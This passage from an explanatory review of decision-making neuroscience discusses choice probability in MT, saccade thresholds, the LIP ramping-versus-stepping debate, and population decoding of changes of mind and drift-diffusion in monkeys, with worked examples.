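Because neurons in MT supply the evidence, chance fluctuations in their firing should sway the choice slightly. Britten, Newsome and colleagues looked for this effect in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons in macaque MT* (1996) by comparing trials that had the same motion strength and direction but ended in different choices. Their measure, choice probability, is the probability that a neuron fired more on a randomly drawn trial that ended in a choice of its preferred direction than on one that ended in the opposite choice. A value of 0.5 means the firing contains no information about the choice, and 1 means it separates the choices perfectly.

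Across 299 neurons in four monkeys, the mean choice probability was about 0.55. An average neuron fired only about 7 per cent more before choices of its preferred direction. At 0 per cent coherence, a quarter of the neurons had choice probabilities significantly different from 0.5. The effect appeared within 50 milliseconds of the start of the neuron's response and lasted as long as the dots were on screen. It shrank or disappeared when the experimenters changed the task so that the neuron's direction signal was less useful.

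A choice probability of 0.55 is even weaker than it looks, because it describes a comparison between two trials. If the spike counts before the two choices follow normal distributions with equal spread, their averages lie 0.18 standard deviations apart. An observer guessing the choice from one trial's spike count would then be right about 53.5 per cent of the time, provided the monkey makes both choices equally often.

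A neuron can also have a choice probability above 0.5 without influencing the choice, because neurons share some of their fluctuations. Its firing can predict the choice if it rises and falls with that of neurons that do influence the choice. Britten and colleagues concluded that the monkey probably pools signals from many neurons.

### A threshold for movement in the frontal eye field

Doug Hanes and Jeffrey Schall reported in 1996 that a saccade starts when the firing of movement-related neurons in the frontal eye field reaches a fixed level. Reaction times varied because the firing took more or less time to reach that level. If a neuron's firing rises steadily from 20 to 100 spikes per second in 100 milliseconds, a rise half as steep would take 200 milliseconds. *Motor selection dynamics in FEF explain the reaction time variance of saccades* lists several later studies that also found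 that saccades started later when firing built up more slowly.

Hanes, Patterson and Schall (1998) used the stop-signal task and its race model to test whether these neurons could control the movement. A neuron can help to cancel the saccade only if its firing changes before the stop process finishes. In the earlier example the stop process took 220 milliseconds, so a change 250 milliseconds after the stop signal would come too late. When the monkeys stopped successfully, the firing of movement-related neurons began to rise towards the threshold but fell before the stop process finished. When they failed to stop, the firing reached the threshold and the eyes moved.

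Ray, Pouget and Schall (2009), in *Functional Distinction Between Visuomovement and Movement Neurons in Macaque Frontal Eye Field*, noted that the earlier stop-signal studies had grouped neurons that fire only for movements with neurons that also respond to visual stimuli. It is also unclear how fixed the threshold is. *Threshold mechanism for saccade initiation in frontal eye field and superior colliculus* describes the evidence as conflicting and reports a test of the idea in which monkeys had to look sometimes towards a stimulus and sometimes away from it. In *Removal of inhibition uncovers latent movement potential during preparation*, the experimenters triggered saccades early with blinks, and their results cast doubt on whether firing must reach a fixed level.

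Even where the threshold holds, it predicts when a movement will start. A monkey can choose a target and still cancel the saccade, so activity below the threshold does not show that the monkey is still deliberating.

### How steps average to a ramp

Suppose a neuron fires at 20 spikes per second until some moment in the trial, then jumps to 60 and stays there. The table shows its underlying firing rate on five trials, with jumps at 300, 400, 500, 600 and 700 milliseconds.

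| Time of jump | 250 ms | 350 ms | 450 ms | 550 ms | 650 ms | 750 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 400 ms | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 500 ms | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 600 ms | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 700 ms | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Average | 20 | 28 | 36 | 44 | 52 | 60 |

The average climbs steadily by 80 spikes per second, per second, which is close to the slope that Roitman and Shadlen measured for strong motion. Yet the neuron never fires at 28, 36, 44 or 52 spikes per second on any trial. If F(t) is the fraction of trials on which the neuron has jumped by time t, then

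average rate = 20 + 40 F(t).

The average therefore shows how the jump times are distributed. If stronger motion makes the jumps come earlier and closer together, the ramp becomes steeper, so a slope that depends on coherence doesn't rule out steps either.

Inspecting a single trial cannot show whether the firing rate ramped or stepped, because the spikes are too sparse. If spiking is Poisson, the probability that the neuron fires four spikes in a tenth of a second is 9 per cent at a rate of 20 spikes per second, 20 per cent at 40 (the middle of a ramp), and 13 per cent at 60. A count of four therefore slightly favours the ramp, but any of the three rates could easily have produced it. To tell ramps from steps, an analyst has to combine such weak evidence over whole spike trains and many trials.

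### Fitting both accounts to spike trains

Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, did this for 40 LIP neurons that strongly distinguished the two choices and whose average firing ramped. The monkey watched the dots for a set time and answered half a second after they disappeared. The analysis covered the period from 200 milliseconds after the dots appeared to 200 milliseconds after they disappeared.

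In their ramping model, the firing rate followed a drift-diffusion process, whose drift depended on coherence, until it reached an upper bound and stayed there. In their stepping model, the rate began at a neutral level and jumped once, up or down, at a random time. Coherence affected the direction and timing of the jump. Both models generated spikes by a Poisson process, and the researchers fitted them without using the monkey's choices.

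They compared the models with the deviance information criterion, a score that rewards a model for making the recorded spikes probable and penalises it for flexibility. The stepping model scored better for 31 of the 40 neurons. The difference was large enough to be strong evidence for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in 6.

Both models reproduced the average firing well, with the stepping model explaining 94 per cent of its variance and the ramping model 78 per cent. They differed more in how well they reproduced the variability of spike counts between trials. The stepping model explained 40 per cent of the changes in this variability over time and across conditions. The ramping model scored −0.49, worse than a constant prediction would have. In particular, it failed to reproduce the decline in variability when strong motion pointed away from the response field.

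The direction of the inferred step also predicted the monkey's choice better than the neuron's spike count did. When Latimer and colleagues aligned the trials by the inferred time of the step, the average firing rate was flat on both sides with a sharp change between. But picking the moment of greatest change on each trial tends to produce a sharp change there anyway. They acknowledged that this result could not rule out ramping and relied on the formal comparison instead.

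### Objections to the comparison

A formal comparison can only show which of the included models fits best. In *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"*, Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) argued that the ramping model Latimer and colleagues tested was unrealistic. The monkey's accuracy did not improve with longer viewing over the range tested, which suggests that it used evidence from only part of the viewing time. Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues estimated from a later experiment with the same monkey that it typically accumulated evidence for about 250 milliseconds. They thought it could have done so for anywhere from 70 to 310 milliseconds in the data that Latimer and colleagues analysed, although the dots stayed on for 500 to 1,000 milliseconds.

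If accumulation is that brief, it can start at different times on different trials. Suppose it lasts from 300 to 550 milliseconds on one trial and from 600 to 850 on another. A step at 425 milliseconds approximates the first trial and a step at 725 the second. In the ramping model, the ramp had to start at the same time on both trials, so the model would fit at least one badly even though both contain ramps. Shadlen and colleagues added that the monkey might have been using extrema detection, in which case any real steps would reflect the monkey's strategy and not a general rule for LIP.

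They also argued that steps could not explain results from other experiments. In the shapes task described earlier, LIP firing changes by a graded amount after each shape. If each neuron stepped only once per decision, later shapes should have less effect on average, since more neurons would already have stepped, but the recordings did not show this decline. In a version where the monkeys decided when to stop looking at shapes, Kira, Yang and Shadlen (2015) found that LIP firing followed the accumulated log likelihood ratio and reached about the same level each time before the monkeys committed to a choice. These results are strong evidence against a single step per decision as a general rule for LIP, but weaker evidence about the dot task, where the clues arrive continuously and an animal could use a different strategy.

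Latimer and colleagues had also applied their models to the reaction-time recordings of Roitman and Shadlen and reported similar results. Shadlen and colleagues replied that this analysis included only 16 of the 54 neurons, that only 10 of those ramped in the usual way, and that the diffusion model fit 4 of those 10 better. The analysis also included many trials with strong motion, where ramps are so short that they resemble steps.

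In their *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"* (2016), Latimer and colleagues said that they had never made the extrapolations their critics were attacking. They said they had found that steps gave a better statistical description of most of these LIP spike trains than diffusion to a bound did. That narrower claim is compatible with the results from the shapes task. But the original paper had also suggested that accumulation "may be implemented by stochastic steps", and even the narrower claim is of little interest if a more realistic ramping model would have fitted better.

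Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, pointed out that the ramping model had an upper bound on the firing rate but nothing to stop the rate from falling. When strong motion pointed away from the response field, recorded firing fell quickly and then levelled off at about 10 spikes per second, whereas the model's rate kept falling to nearly zero. At 10 spikes per second, a neuron fires about five spikes in half a second. A model that predicts 0.5 spikes per second gives that count a probability of about 6 in a million, compared with 18 per cent for the true rate. A steeper slope would have made the later spike counts this improbable, so the fitted slope was too shallow for the early part of the trial.

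Zylberberg and Shadlen demonstrated this with simulated neurons whose rates followed the diffusion model exactly. The comparison correctly favoured diffusion in all but one data set. They then added a constant 10 spikes per second to every rate, and the comparison strongly favoured steps, even though the addition did not change how the decision evolved. The original test of the method did not reveal this problem because its simulated neurons stopped firing in a way that real LIP neurons usually do not.

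This simulation is the most damaging objection because it shows that the method could find steps where there were none, but it does not show that the 31 neurons ramped.

Zoltowski and colleagues (2019) revised the comparison in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*. They first allowed spiking in both models to depart from a Poisson process, and the stepping model still described more neurons better than the ramping model did. When they also gave the ramping model a baseline above zero and made its firing rate level off at high values, it accounted for roughly as many neurons as the stepping model.

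The changes also made the ramp and step accounts harder to tell apart. If the firing rate has a floor and levels off near its maximum, a continuous process can keep it near one level for a while, move it quickly through the middle and then hold it near another level. The resulting spikes look much like those from a step.

### What one neuron at a time could not settle

Even a perfect classification of every neuron would not have answered the main question of what the population does during one decision. Suppose a hundred neurons each step once from 20 to 60 spikes per second. If they all step together, the population jumps from one state to another. If they step at different times, the population's average rate climbs gradually on that single trial, just as the average over trials does in the table. An electrode recording one of these neurons would pick up the same kind of spike train in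 both cases. Latimer and colleagues raised this possibility in their original paper, and said that only simultaneous recordings from several neurons could resolve it.

Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, compare the problem to working out how a flock of birds turns by watching one bird. Repeating the observation does not help much, because each trial is a different decision. A researcher who records neuron A on Monday and neuron B on Tuesday cannot tell whether B had already stepped when A did. A brief change of mind should appear in other neurons at the same moment, so the researcher also cannot distinguish it from random spiking when an unusual burst appears in A. Steinemann and colleagues later used simultaneous recordings in LIP to look for the diffusion that averaging had hidden.

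Most of these studies also included only neurons that kept firing before a delayed saccade or that clearly distinguished the choices, and averaged them as if they all responded alike. But LIP neurons differ in the time course of their firing, and some mix decision signals with visual responses unrelated to the choice. A smooth average over neurons can therefore hide differences between cells, just as an average over trials can hide steps.

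## Decoding choices and changes of mind from many neurons at once

When many neurons are recorded together, a change of mind within a single trial can appear as the DV crossing zero. But random spiking can also push the DV across zero, so a crossing does not by itself show that the monkey's leaning changed. In early experiments of this kind, researchers fitted their decoders after the recordings ended, and could compare a decoded reversal only with what the monkey happened to do next.

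### Choices and reversals in prefrontal cortex

In *Dynamics of Neural Population Responses in Prefrontal Cortex Indicate Changes of Mind*, Kiani, Cueva and colleagues (2014) recorded from a patch of prefrontal cortex four millimetres square, in area 8Ar, while two monkeys judged moving dots. An array of 96 electrodes picked up 100 to 250 units at a time. Each unit was either one neuron or a few whose spikes the researchers could not separate. The dots appeared for 800 milliseconds. After a variable delay, a go signal cued the monkey to look at one of two targets.

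The decoder was a logistic regression trained to predict the monkey's choices. The researchers fitted separate weights for successive 100-millisecond windows and included every unit, whether or not it seemed to prefer a direction. On held-out trials, accuracy was near chance when the dots appeared, began to climb about 200 milliseconds later and was almost perfect just before the eye movement. In the last 100 milliseconds before the go signal, accuracy averaged 86 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the average single unit. The population also did better than the best single unit in each session.

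On most trials, the DV moved away from zero while the dots were on and then stayed on the same side. On a minority of trials, it crossed zero to the other side, sometimes during the delay, when no dots were shown.

The variable delay made it possible to check these crossings. In seven of the 15 sessions, it lasted 323, 510, 698, 885 or 1,073 milliseconds, chosen at random. The monkey could not know how long each delay would last, so its choices on short trials show what it would have chosen on long trials had they ended sooner. The decoder predicted the choice on 76 per cent of the trials with the shortest delays and 87 per cent of those with the longest. A leaning decoded early in a long delay is therefore usually, but not always, the choice the monkey would have made at that moment.

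*Changes of mind in decision-making* (Resulaj, Kiani, Wolpert and Shadlen, 2009) provided the behavioural benchmark. A person or monkey can lean towards one choice before the brain has processed all the evidence, and the remaining evidence may then reverse that leaning. Since more evidence improves accuracy on average, these changes of mind should correct more errors than they introduce. They should be rarer when the motion is strong, because strong motion seldom produces evidence for the wrong side. They should also become rarer with time, as commitment becomes more likely.

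As expected, the decoded reversals in the delay were more frequent when motion was weak, went from the wrong target to the right one more often than the reverse, and declined steadily as the delay went on. Reversals while the dots were still moving showed similar patterns, but Kiani and colleagues were more cautious about them because the dots always lasted 800 milliseconds, so there were no shorter trials to check against. The decline over time also depended on how long a leaning had to last before it counted, and a longer minimum could eliminate it.

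### How an imperfect decoder can imitate a change of mind

In the delay, Kiani and colleagues counted any change of sign between two successive windows as a possible change of mind, and acknowledged that this lenient rule would let in some false ones. Decoding errors could produce a lot of them. Suppose a monkey settles on a choice before the delay begins and never wavers, and that its choice is correct on 90 per cent of trials. Suppose also that the decoder matches that choice 76 per cent of the time in an early window and 87 per cent in a late one, and that its errors in the two windows are unrelated. The fraction of trials with a decoded reversal is then

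0.76 × 0.13 + 0.24 × 0.87 = 0.31,

although the monkey never changes its mind.

These false reversals would even look corrective. The decoded leaning would move from the wrong target to the right one on 20 per cent of trials, and the other way on only 11 per cent. A decoder that improves over time drifts towards the monkey's final choice, and that choice is usually correct. If c is the monkey's accuracy and a₁ and a₂ are the decoder's accuracies in the early and late windows, the difference between the two rates is

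(2c − 1)(a₂ − a₁).

Like the measured difference, it grows as the motion gets stronger and c rises. False reversals would also be more common early in the delay and on weak motion if the DV were closer to zero in those cases. A noisy decoder could therefore reproduce all three patterns, at least roughly, even if the monkey never changed its mind.

The monkeys chose correctly no more often on trials with a decoded reversal than on other trials of the same difficulty and delay. Kiani and colleagues inferred that the monkeys had changed their minds mainly on trials that began badly, perhaps after a lapse of attention. But decoding errors unrelated to the monkeys' performance would give the same result.

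None of this shows that the reversals were false. The researchers also tried stricter rules, such as requiring a swing from high certainty about one target to high certainty about the other, and their findings did not depend on the rule. But the experiment could not measure how often the decoder would show a reversal when the monkey had no reason to change its mind.

### Training on forced choices

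Wallis (2018), in *Decoding Cognitive Processes from Neural Ensembles*, describes the underlying difficulty as finding a ground truth. Training a decoder requires examples with known labels, but nobody can see which way a monkey is leaning in the middle of a decision. Using the final choice as the label assumes the monkey favoured that target all along, which is wrong on exactly the trials that contain a change of mind. The alternative is to train the decoder on cases where the experimenter knows what the activity should represent, and then apply it to open choices.

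Neurons in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is at a particular place, so a researcher can train a decoder to estimate the rat's position from their activity, using camera recordings of the rat running through a maze. When the rat later pauses at a fork, the decoded position sweeps down one arm and then the other, although the rat has not moved. Wallis notes that these sweeps disappear as the task becomes routine.

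*Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* used the same approach for reaches. Two monkeys traced a path with a finger around barriers on a screen to reach one of two targets. On forced-choice trials a barrier blocked one target, so the experimenters knew which reach the monkey had to plan. On free-choice trials the monkey could reach either target for the same reward. Two arrays, over PMd and primary motor cortex, recorded 96 to 196 units at once.

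The researchers trained a linear decoder only on forced choices and used the same weights throughout the delay, so any change in the decoded leaning had to come from a change in neural activity. In trials with short delays, accuracy levelled off 200 to 250 milliseconds after the maze appeared. By 200 milliseconds before the reach, the decoder was right on 99 per cent of forced choices in one monkey and 94 per cent in the other. It was right on 96 and 88 per cent of free choices in the larger datasets, and 80 per cent in two smaller ones. These figures describe favourable conditions, because the researchers left out recordings from which they could not decode the choice.

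Applying the decoder to free choices assumes that the neurons represent a plan in the same way whether or not the monkey had an alternative. The recordings supported this, since 102 of the 104 units with a clear preference preferred the same target in both kinds of trial, and retraining the decoder on free choices did not improve it. Most neurons also took about the same time to reflect the target in both, so the monkeys usually made a first choice as quickly as they could identify the target when only one was open.

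The researchers counted a reversal only if the decoded value was at least ten times as likely under one forced choice as under the other at one moment, and at least ten times as likely under the opposite choice at another. They compared free and forced choices, and on some trials they changed the maze during the delay to encourage a change of mind.

| Situation | Monkey's choice | Trials with a decoded reversal |
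|---|---|---|
| One target blocked throughout | The open target | 2% |
| Both targets open, maze unchanged | Either target | 13% |
| Blocked target opens during the delay | The target that was open all along | 5% |
| Blocked target opens during the delay | The newly opened target | 40% |
| Harder target becomes easy during the delay | The target that was easy all along | 12% |
| Harder target becomes easy during the delay | The target that became easy | 41% |

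The monkey had nothing to reconsider on forced choices, so the 2 per cent reversal rate on those trials is an estimate of how often noise alone produces a reversal. The prefrontal experiment had no such estimate. The rate on free choices was more than six times as high. It ranged from 3 to 24 per cent across datasets, but in every dataset it was higher than the rate on forced choices. Noise could be somewhat greater on free choices, where the decoder was less accurate, but it would have to be much greater to account for the whole difference.

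The decoder also missed many changes. A monkey that chose a newly opened target had presumably been planning to reach for the other one, yet the decoder showed no reversal in 60 per cent of those trials. Kaufman and colleagues suggested that the monkeys revised many plans just before moving or during the reach, outside the decoded period. Some reversals were visible in the reach itself, as the finger set off towards one target and then turned sharply towards the other.

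### Hesitation, and the limits of hidden reversals

A decoded reversal is most convincing when it has an observable consequence. Kaufman and colleagues examined trials in which a barrier blocked one of two open targets around the time of the go signal. If the decoder had just shown the monkey leaning towards the target that became blocked, the monkey had to make a new plan and should have been slower. One monkey took 68 milliseconds longer on these trials than when it had been leaning towards the other target. In the second monkey, the difference was 24 milliseconds and not statistically significant.

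In one dataset, when the monkey had to move as soon as the maze appeared, the median reaction time was also 56 milliseconds longer for choices between two open targets than for forced choices. On the slowest trials, the activity 100 milliseconds after the maze appeared often indicated the target that the monkey did not choose, as if a wrong or weak first plan had delayed the reach.

The monkey sometimes reacted more slowly even though the decoded choice never wavered. This happened when a second target opened at the last moment and the monkey ignored it, with a median delay of 21 milliseconds in one dataset. The monkey apparently kept its plan but hesitated to carry it out, so a decoder of direction cannot detect every kind of doubt.

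The monkeys also reversed during the delay and then reached smoothly, with no outward sign of having reconsidered. Short-delay trials show that the decoder is reliable on average, and forced choices show that false reversals are rare, so most of the decoded reversals were probably real. But these controls can't confirm any particular reversal. If the decoded leaning switches from left to right at 400 milliseconds and the monkey reaches right at 900, the researcher has no record of what the monkey would have done at 350. Later experiments addressed this by decoding in real time and ending the trial when a reversal occurred.

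A real change in the recorded activity may not reflect a change in the monkey's preference. In areas that plan reaches, it may mean only that the monkey briefly prepared the other reach without deciding in favour of it. When the researchers decoded the two areas separately, both often showed the same reversal, which makes a chance fluctuation in one area less likely. But Kaufman and colleagues acknowledged that both areas could be reflecting a decision made elsewhere.

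### Alternating values in orbitofrontal cortex

Erin Rich and Joni Wallis (2016) used the same kind of training to follow something more abstract than a planned movement. They recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the base of the frontal lobe that people and monkeys need for value-based choices. Two monkeys learned which reward each of several pictures predicted. Wallis recounts that the researchers usually recorded only 10 to 20 neurons at a time. They trained a decoder to identify a picture's value from the neurons' activity, then applied it while the monkey chose between two pictures.

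The decoded value alternated between those of the two pictures, often with high decoding confidence for each. It alternated more often on trials where the monkey chose the less valuable picture. The monkey chose faster when the activity represented the chosen picture's value more strongly relative to the other's, but the activity did not have to be in any particular state when the monkey responded. The decoded variable is the value that the neurons represent at the moment, and a switch between pictures may be part of comparing them, without any change in which one the monkey favours.

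Balewski, Elston and colleagues (2023), in *Value dynamics affect choice preparation during decision-making*, replicated these results with larger recordings, 883 orbitofrontal neurons over 18 sessions. They sorted 16 pictures into four levels of value and trained the decoder on forced trials, where the monkey saw only one picture. The decoder identified the level on 52 to 54 per cent of these trials, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Because this accuracy was modest, they counted only sustained periods, in which the decoding strength for one level stayed at more than double its baseline for about 35 milliseconds.

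Each choice offered only two of the four value levels, so the researchers could gauge the decoder's errors by how often it indicated one of the other two. It indicated the values on offer more often and for longer than the absent ones, especially the value of the picture the monkey chose. The researchers also removed one neuron at a time and decoded the value from the rest. The removed neuron tended to represent the same value as the others at that moment. Random spiking in the remaining neurons could not explain this agreement, although noise shared by all the neurons might.

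The same recordings suggest how alternating values could lead to an action. Neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, increasingly represented the direction of the coming lever movement over its last 300 milliseconds. This signal was stronger 100 milliseconds after the orbitofrontal cortex represented the chosen value than after it represented the unchosen one. Balewski and colleagues compared periods from the same trials and at similar times, so easier choices or a later stage of the decision could not explain the difference. The effect was hard to see in single neurons and was significant in only 18 of 184. An area that adds up the values as they alternate would tend to favour the better picture, because its value is represented more often and for longer.

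Balewski, Knudsen and Wallis (2022) had earlier separated this slow process from a fast one in *Fast and slow contributions to decision-making in corticostriatal circuits*. They recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex and the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain that helps to direct the eyes towards rewards. A decoder predicted the direction of the lever movement from caudate activity. Its accuracy peaked at 74 per cent in one monkey, 220 milliseconds after the pictures appeared, and at 82 per cent in the other, after 275 milliseconds. The median lever responses came later, at 666 and 454 milliseconds. The caudate signal closely followed each monkey's first glance, which went to the picture it later chose on 84 and 91 per cent of free trials.

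The orbitofrontal cortex kept alternating between the values of the two options, wherever the monkey first looked and however strong the caudate signal was. A choice could therefore be fairly predictable from caudate activity while the orbitofrontal cortex was still representing both options in turn. Researchers might conclude that the decision was over within a quarter of a second if they recorded only the caudate, or that the monkey was still undecided when it moved if they recorded only the orbitofrontal cortex.

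The link to choice times shows that the alternation is related to deliberation, but it remains unclear whether the alternation affects the choice. The orbitofrontal activity might simply follow the monkey's attention as it shifts between the pictures without eye movements. Balewski, Elston and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the activity represented each value for only 70 to 80 milliseconds and an ordinary fixation lasts about 200, but they could not rule it out. Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022) describe a continuing dispute over whether the orbitofrontal cortex is involved in choosing at all, or mainly in learning.

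### When the decision moves to other neurons

A decoder with fixed weights assumes that the same neurons carry the decision throughout a trial. *Decision formation in parietal cortex transcends a fixed frame of reference* (So and Shadlen, 2022) showed that this assumption fails in LIP when the eyes move. An LIP neuron's response field has a fixed position relative to the centre of gaze, so when the monkey looks elsewhere, the field moves off the answer target and another neuron's field moves onto it.

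The experimenters recorded 832 LIP neurons in two monkeys. In one task the monkey watched the dots, looked away to a neutral target, followed a moving point back to the centre and then chose. While the dots were on, 90 neurons with a response field over an answer target represented the developing decision, but they stopped as soon as the gaze shifted. Another 177 neurons, whose response fields now covered the targets, represented the choice until the gaze returned, when the original neurons began representing it again.

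An unfinished decision can pass between groups of neurons in the same way. In two further tasks, the monkeys saw an 80-millisecond pulse of motion before the eye movement and another after it, and had to combine them. The second group of neurons had taken no part in the decision when the first pulse appeared, but the activity passed to it scaled with that pulse's strength. In one version, the second pulse appeared while the monkey was looking at the new location, and the second group added the new evidence to what it had received.

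Suppose a researcher trains a decoder while the monkey watches the dots. The weights will be large for the first group of neurons and near zero for the second. When the monkey shifts its gaze, the first group's firing becomes uninformative, and the decoded leaning will move towards whatever value that firing produces. The researcher might take this for a loss of confidence, or even a change of mind if the value crosses zero, although the monkey still remembers its decision. Retraining the decoder for each stage of the trial would solve the problem only if the researcher knew where the monkey was looking.

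The prefrontal and motor-cortex experiments reduced this risk by making the monkeys hold their gaze still until the go signal. People and animals move their eyes freely in everyday decisions, so a decoder might have to account for every eye movement.

### Decisions before an action is known

Most of these decoders predict an action, such as a look to the left or a reach to the right. That works when the monkey knows from the start how it will report its answer. So and Shadlen loosened the link between the decision and the action. In one version of their task, the monkey never made the eye movement that its neurons would have represented at the start of the trial, but the neurons still represented the decision in terms of a target's location.

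In *Abstract deliberation by visuomotor neurons in prefrontal cortex*, Charlton and Goris (2024) asked whether deliberation is a competition between interpretations of a stimulus or between movements. They trained macaques to judge ambiguous images and to report the same judgement with different actions. Population activity in the prefrontal cortex first represented the developing judgement, then the planned movement. Stimulus strength and the monkeys' prior expectations affected how the judgement formed but not how the movement plan formed.

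In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder (2024) found a similar order when monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. Prefrontal neurons represented first the numbers, then the judgement "same" or "different", and then the movement. The activity representing the judgement did not depend on which numbers the monkey had seen or how it would have to respond.

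The training labels then determine which part of the process a decoder can follow. A decoder trained to predict left and right movements will stay near chance while the monkey weighs the images, and its accuracy will rise only when the monkey turns its judgement into a movement plan. This late rise could be mistaken for a late or sudden decision. A decoder trained on the same neurons to predict the monkey's judgements could show the earlier deliberation.

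## What the decision variable does on a single trial

Before a monkey answers, its decision variable may rise gradually with noise, jump once or move towards an attractor, and a decoder could predict the choice equally well in each case. Two research groups have used simultaneous recordings of many neurons to determine which of these happens. One recorded from LIP and found the noisy, gradual rise of drift-diffusion, while the other recorded from PMd and found signs of an attractor.

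### Turning a population into one number

Steinemann and colleagues recorded 54 to 203 LIP neurons at a time, over eight sessions, while two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots and answered when ready. They placed the probes in the right hemisphere, where more neurons represent the left target than the right one. The decision variable they looked for was therefore the running total of evidence for "left" in a race between two accumulators.

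They calculated the decision variable in several ways, each with its own coding direction. One used trials that ended in a leftward choice to find the weights that best turned the population's activity into a straight ramp from −1 to +1. The ramp began 200 milliseconds after the dots appeared and ended 50 milliseconds before the eyes moved. Another used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activity varies most and needs no information about ramps or choices. They also took a plain average of the neurons with response fields over the left target.

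The plain average produced much the same signal without fitting activity to a ramp, so the result is unlikely to be a product of the fitting. With all three methods, the signal ramped when averaged over trials but wandered on single trials. The three methods also gave similar traces for any one trial.

### Two signatures of diffusion

In the drift-diffusion model without bounds, the variance across trials after t seconds is s²t, so it should double between 50 and 100 milliseconds and double again by 200. The value at a later time t₂ is the value at t₁ plus whatever has arrived since, and the new noise does not depend on the old. The covariance of the two values is therefore just the variance of the earlier one, and

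correlation = s²t₁ / √(s²t₁ × s²t₂) = √(t₁/t₂).

Values at 50 and 200 milliseconds should have a correlation of 0.50. For values 50 milliseconds apart, the correlation should rise from 0.71 (between 50 and 100 milliseconds) to 0.87 (between 150 and 200), because the noise added in those 50 milliseconds makes up a smaller share of the total.

Steinemann and colleagues tested both predictions on 5,927 trials with a coherence of 0 or 3.2 per cent. They subtracted the average for each motion condition, then sampled the ramp signal six times during the first 300 milliseconds of accumulation. The variance grew over time, but more slowly towards the end. They attributed the slowing to the bound and to firing rates being unable to fall below zero, both of which limit how far the traces can spread. The 15 correlations between pairs of samples closely followed the predicted pattern. The prediction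 included a correction for smoothing and one fitted parameter, which removed variance due to random spiking and other sources.

These results fit diffusion, but they would also fit a signal that jumps only once per trial. Suppose the jump is one unit up or down with equal probability, at a time drawn uniformly from an interval of length T. By time t, the signal has jumped on a fraction t/T of trials, so its variance is t/T. Only trials with a jump before t₁ contribute to the covariance between t₁ and t₂, so the covariance is t₁/T and the correlation is again √(t₁/t₂). The two tests therefore show that new changes are uncorrelated with old ones, but not whether the changes are many and small or few and large. The single-trial traces looked like diffusion, but random spiking would also make a trace with a single step wander.

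### Predicting which way from when

If a single running total controls the decision, it should determine both which way the eyes move and when. Using only trials that ended in a leftward choice, Steinemann and colleagues trained a decoder to predict whether the monkey would look at the left target within the next 150 milliseconds. Nothing in the training therefore distinguished left from right. They then applied it to all trials and predicted "left" if its output was above the average for that moment and "right" if it was below. These predictions were almost as accurate as those of a decoder trained on the choices themselves.

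This is probably because activity for "left" rises towards a bound as a leftward eye movement approaches, and falls when the evidence favours right. On leftward trials, high activity means the eyes will move soon. Across all trials, it also means they will probably move left.

The weights did not need to change as the decision developed. A choice decoder trained on activity 450 milliseconds after the dots appeared worked almost as well at other times between 300 and 500 milliseconds as decoders trained for those times. The time-specific decoders were about as accurate as a decoder applied to running totals of evidence simulated by a model fitted to the monkeys' behaviour. Most of their errors may therefore have been unavoidable, because evidence that arrived later could still affect the choice.

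By a standard estimate, the population's activity as a whole occupied about 4.4 dimensions. Only the part that tracked the decision lay close to a single line, and even this pattern may depend on the task. When monkeys used separate eye movements to report the end of the decision and its direction, So and colleagues found that the coding directions for timing and choice were almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.014 in one monkey and 0.017 in the other. In the standard task, the similarity between the timing and ramp directions was 0.67.

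The timing and choice decoders in the newer task also relied on largely different neurons, but a single accumulation process explained the behaviour of both monkeys, and fluctuations in the choice signal predicted later fluctuations in the timing signal. A decoder trained on timing can apparently reveal direction when one eye movement reports both, but it would probably reveal little about direction when the reports are separate.

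### Later samples absorb earlier ones

Steinemann and colleagues tested whether later values of the signal make earlier ones redundant, as they should in a running total. They used trials with weak motion and reaction times of at least 670 milliseconds. At each moment from 200 to 500 milliseconds after the dots appeared, they measured how well the signal predicted the choice and the reaction time, beyond what the motion itself predicted. Both relationships grew stronger with time. A jump in the signal that occurred only just before the eye movement could not explain them, because the samples came well before any response.

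They then added a sample from 550 milliseconds to the analysis. If it takes over the predictive power of an earlier sample, it is said to mediate the earlier sample's effect. For reaction times, the calculation uses a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two quantities after accounting for a third. If r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the earlier and later samples with reaction time, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other, then

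partial correlation = (r₁ − r₂r₁₂) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₁₂²)).

Suppose the samples come from a perfect diffusion process that starts at 200 milliseconds. The values at 400 and 550 milliseconds then have a correlation of √(200/350), or 0.76. If the later value has a correlation of −0.40 with reaction time, the earlier one has a correlation of −0.30, and its partial correlation after accounting for the later value is zero. Now suppose that half the variance of each sample is unrelated noise. The earlier sample's correlation with reaction time is then −0.21, and accounting for the later sample reduces it only to −0.12. The earlier sample still helps predict reaction time because the later one is a noisy measurement of the diffusion process.

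The 48 comparisons covered eight sessions, three versions of the signal and two outcomes (choice and reaction time). The later sample significantly reduced the earlier one's predictive power in 47 of them. The reduction was incomplete, but similar to that in simulated populations of noisy, weakly correlated neurons. When the researchers shuffled the weights among the neurons, the signal had little or no power to predict behaviour.

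The signal from a different group of LIP neurons was related to the choice but failed this test. These neurons responded to the direction of the dots, much as neurons in MT do. Their activity predicted the choice weakly, and the prediction did not improve over time. A later sample of their activity accounted for very little of an earlier sample's predictive power. These results are as expected if the neurons signal the current evidence without accumulating it.

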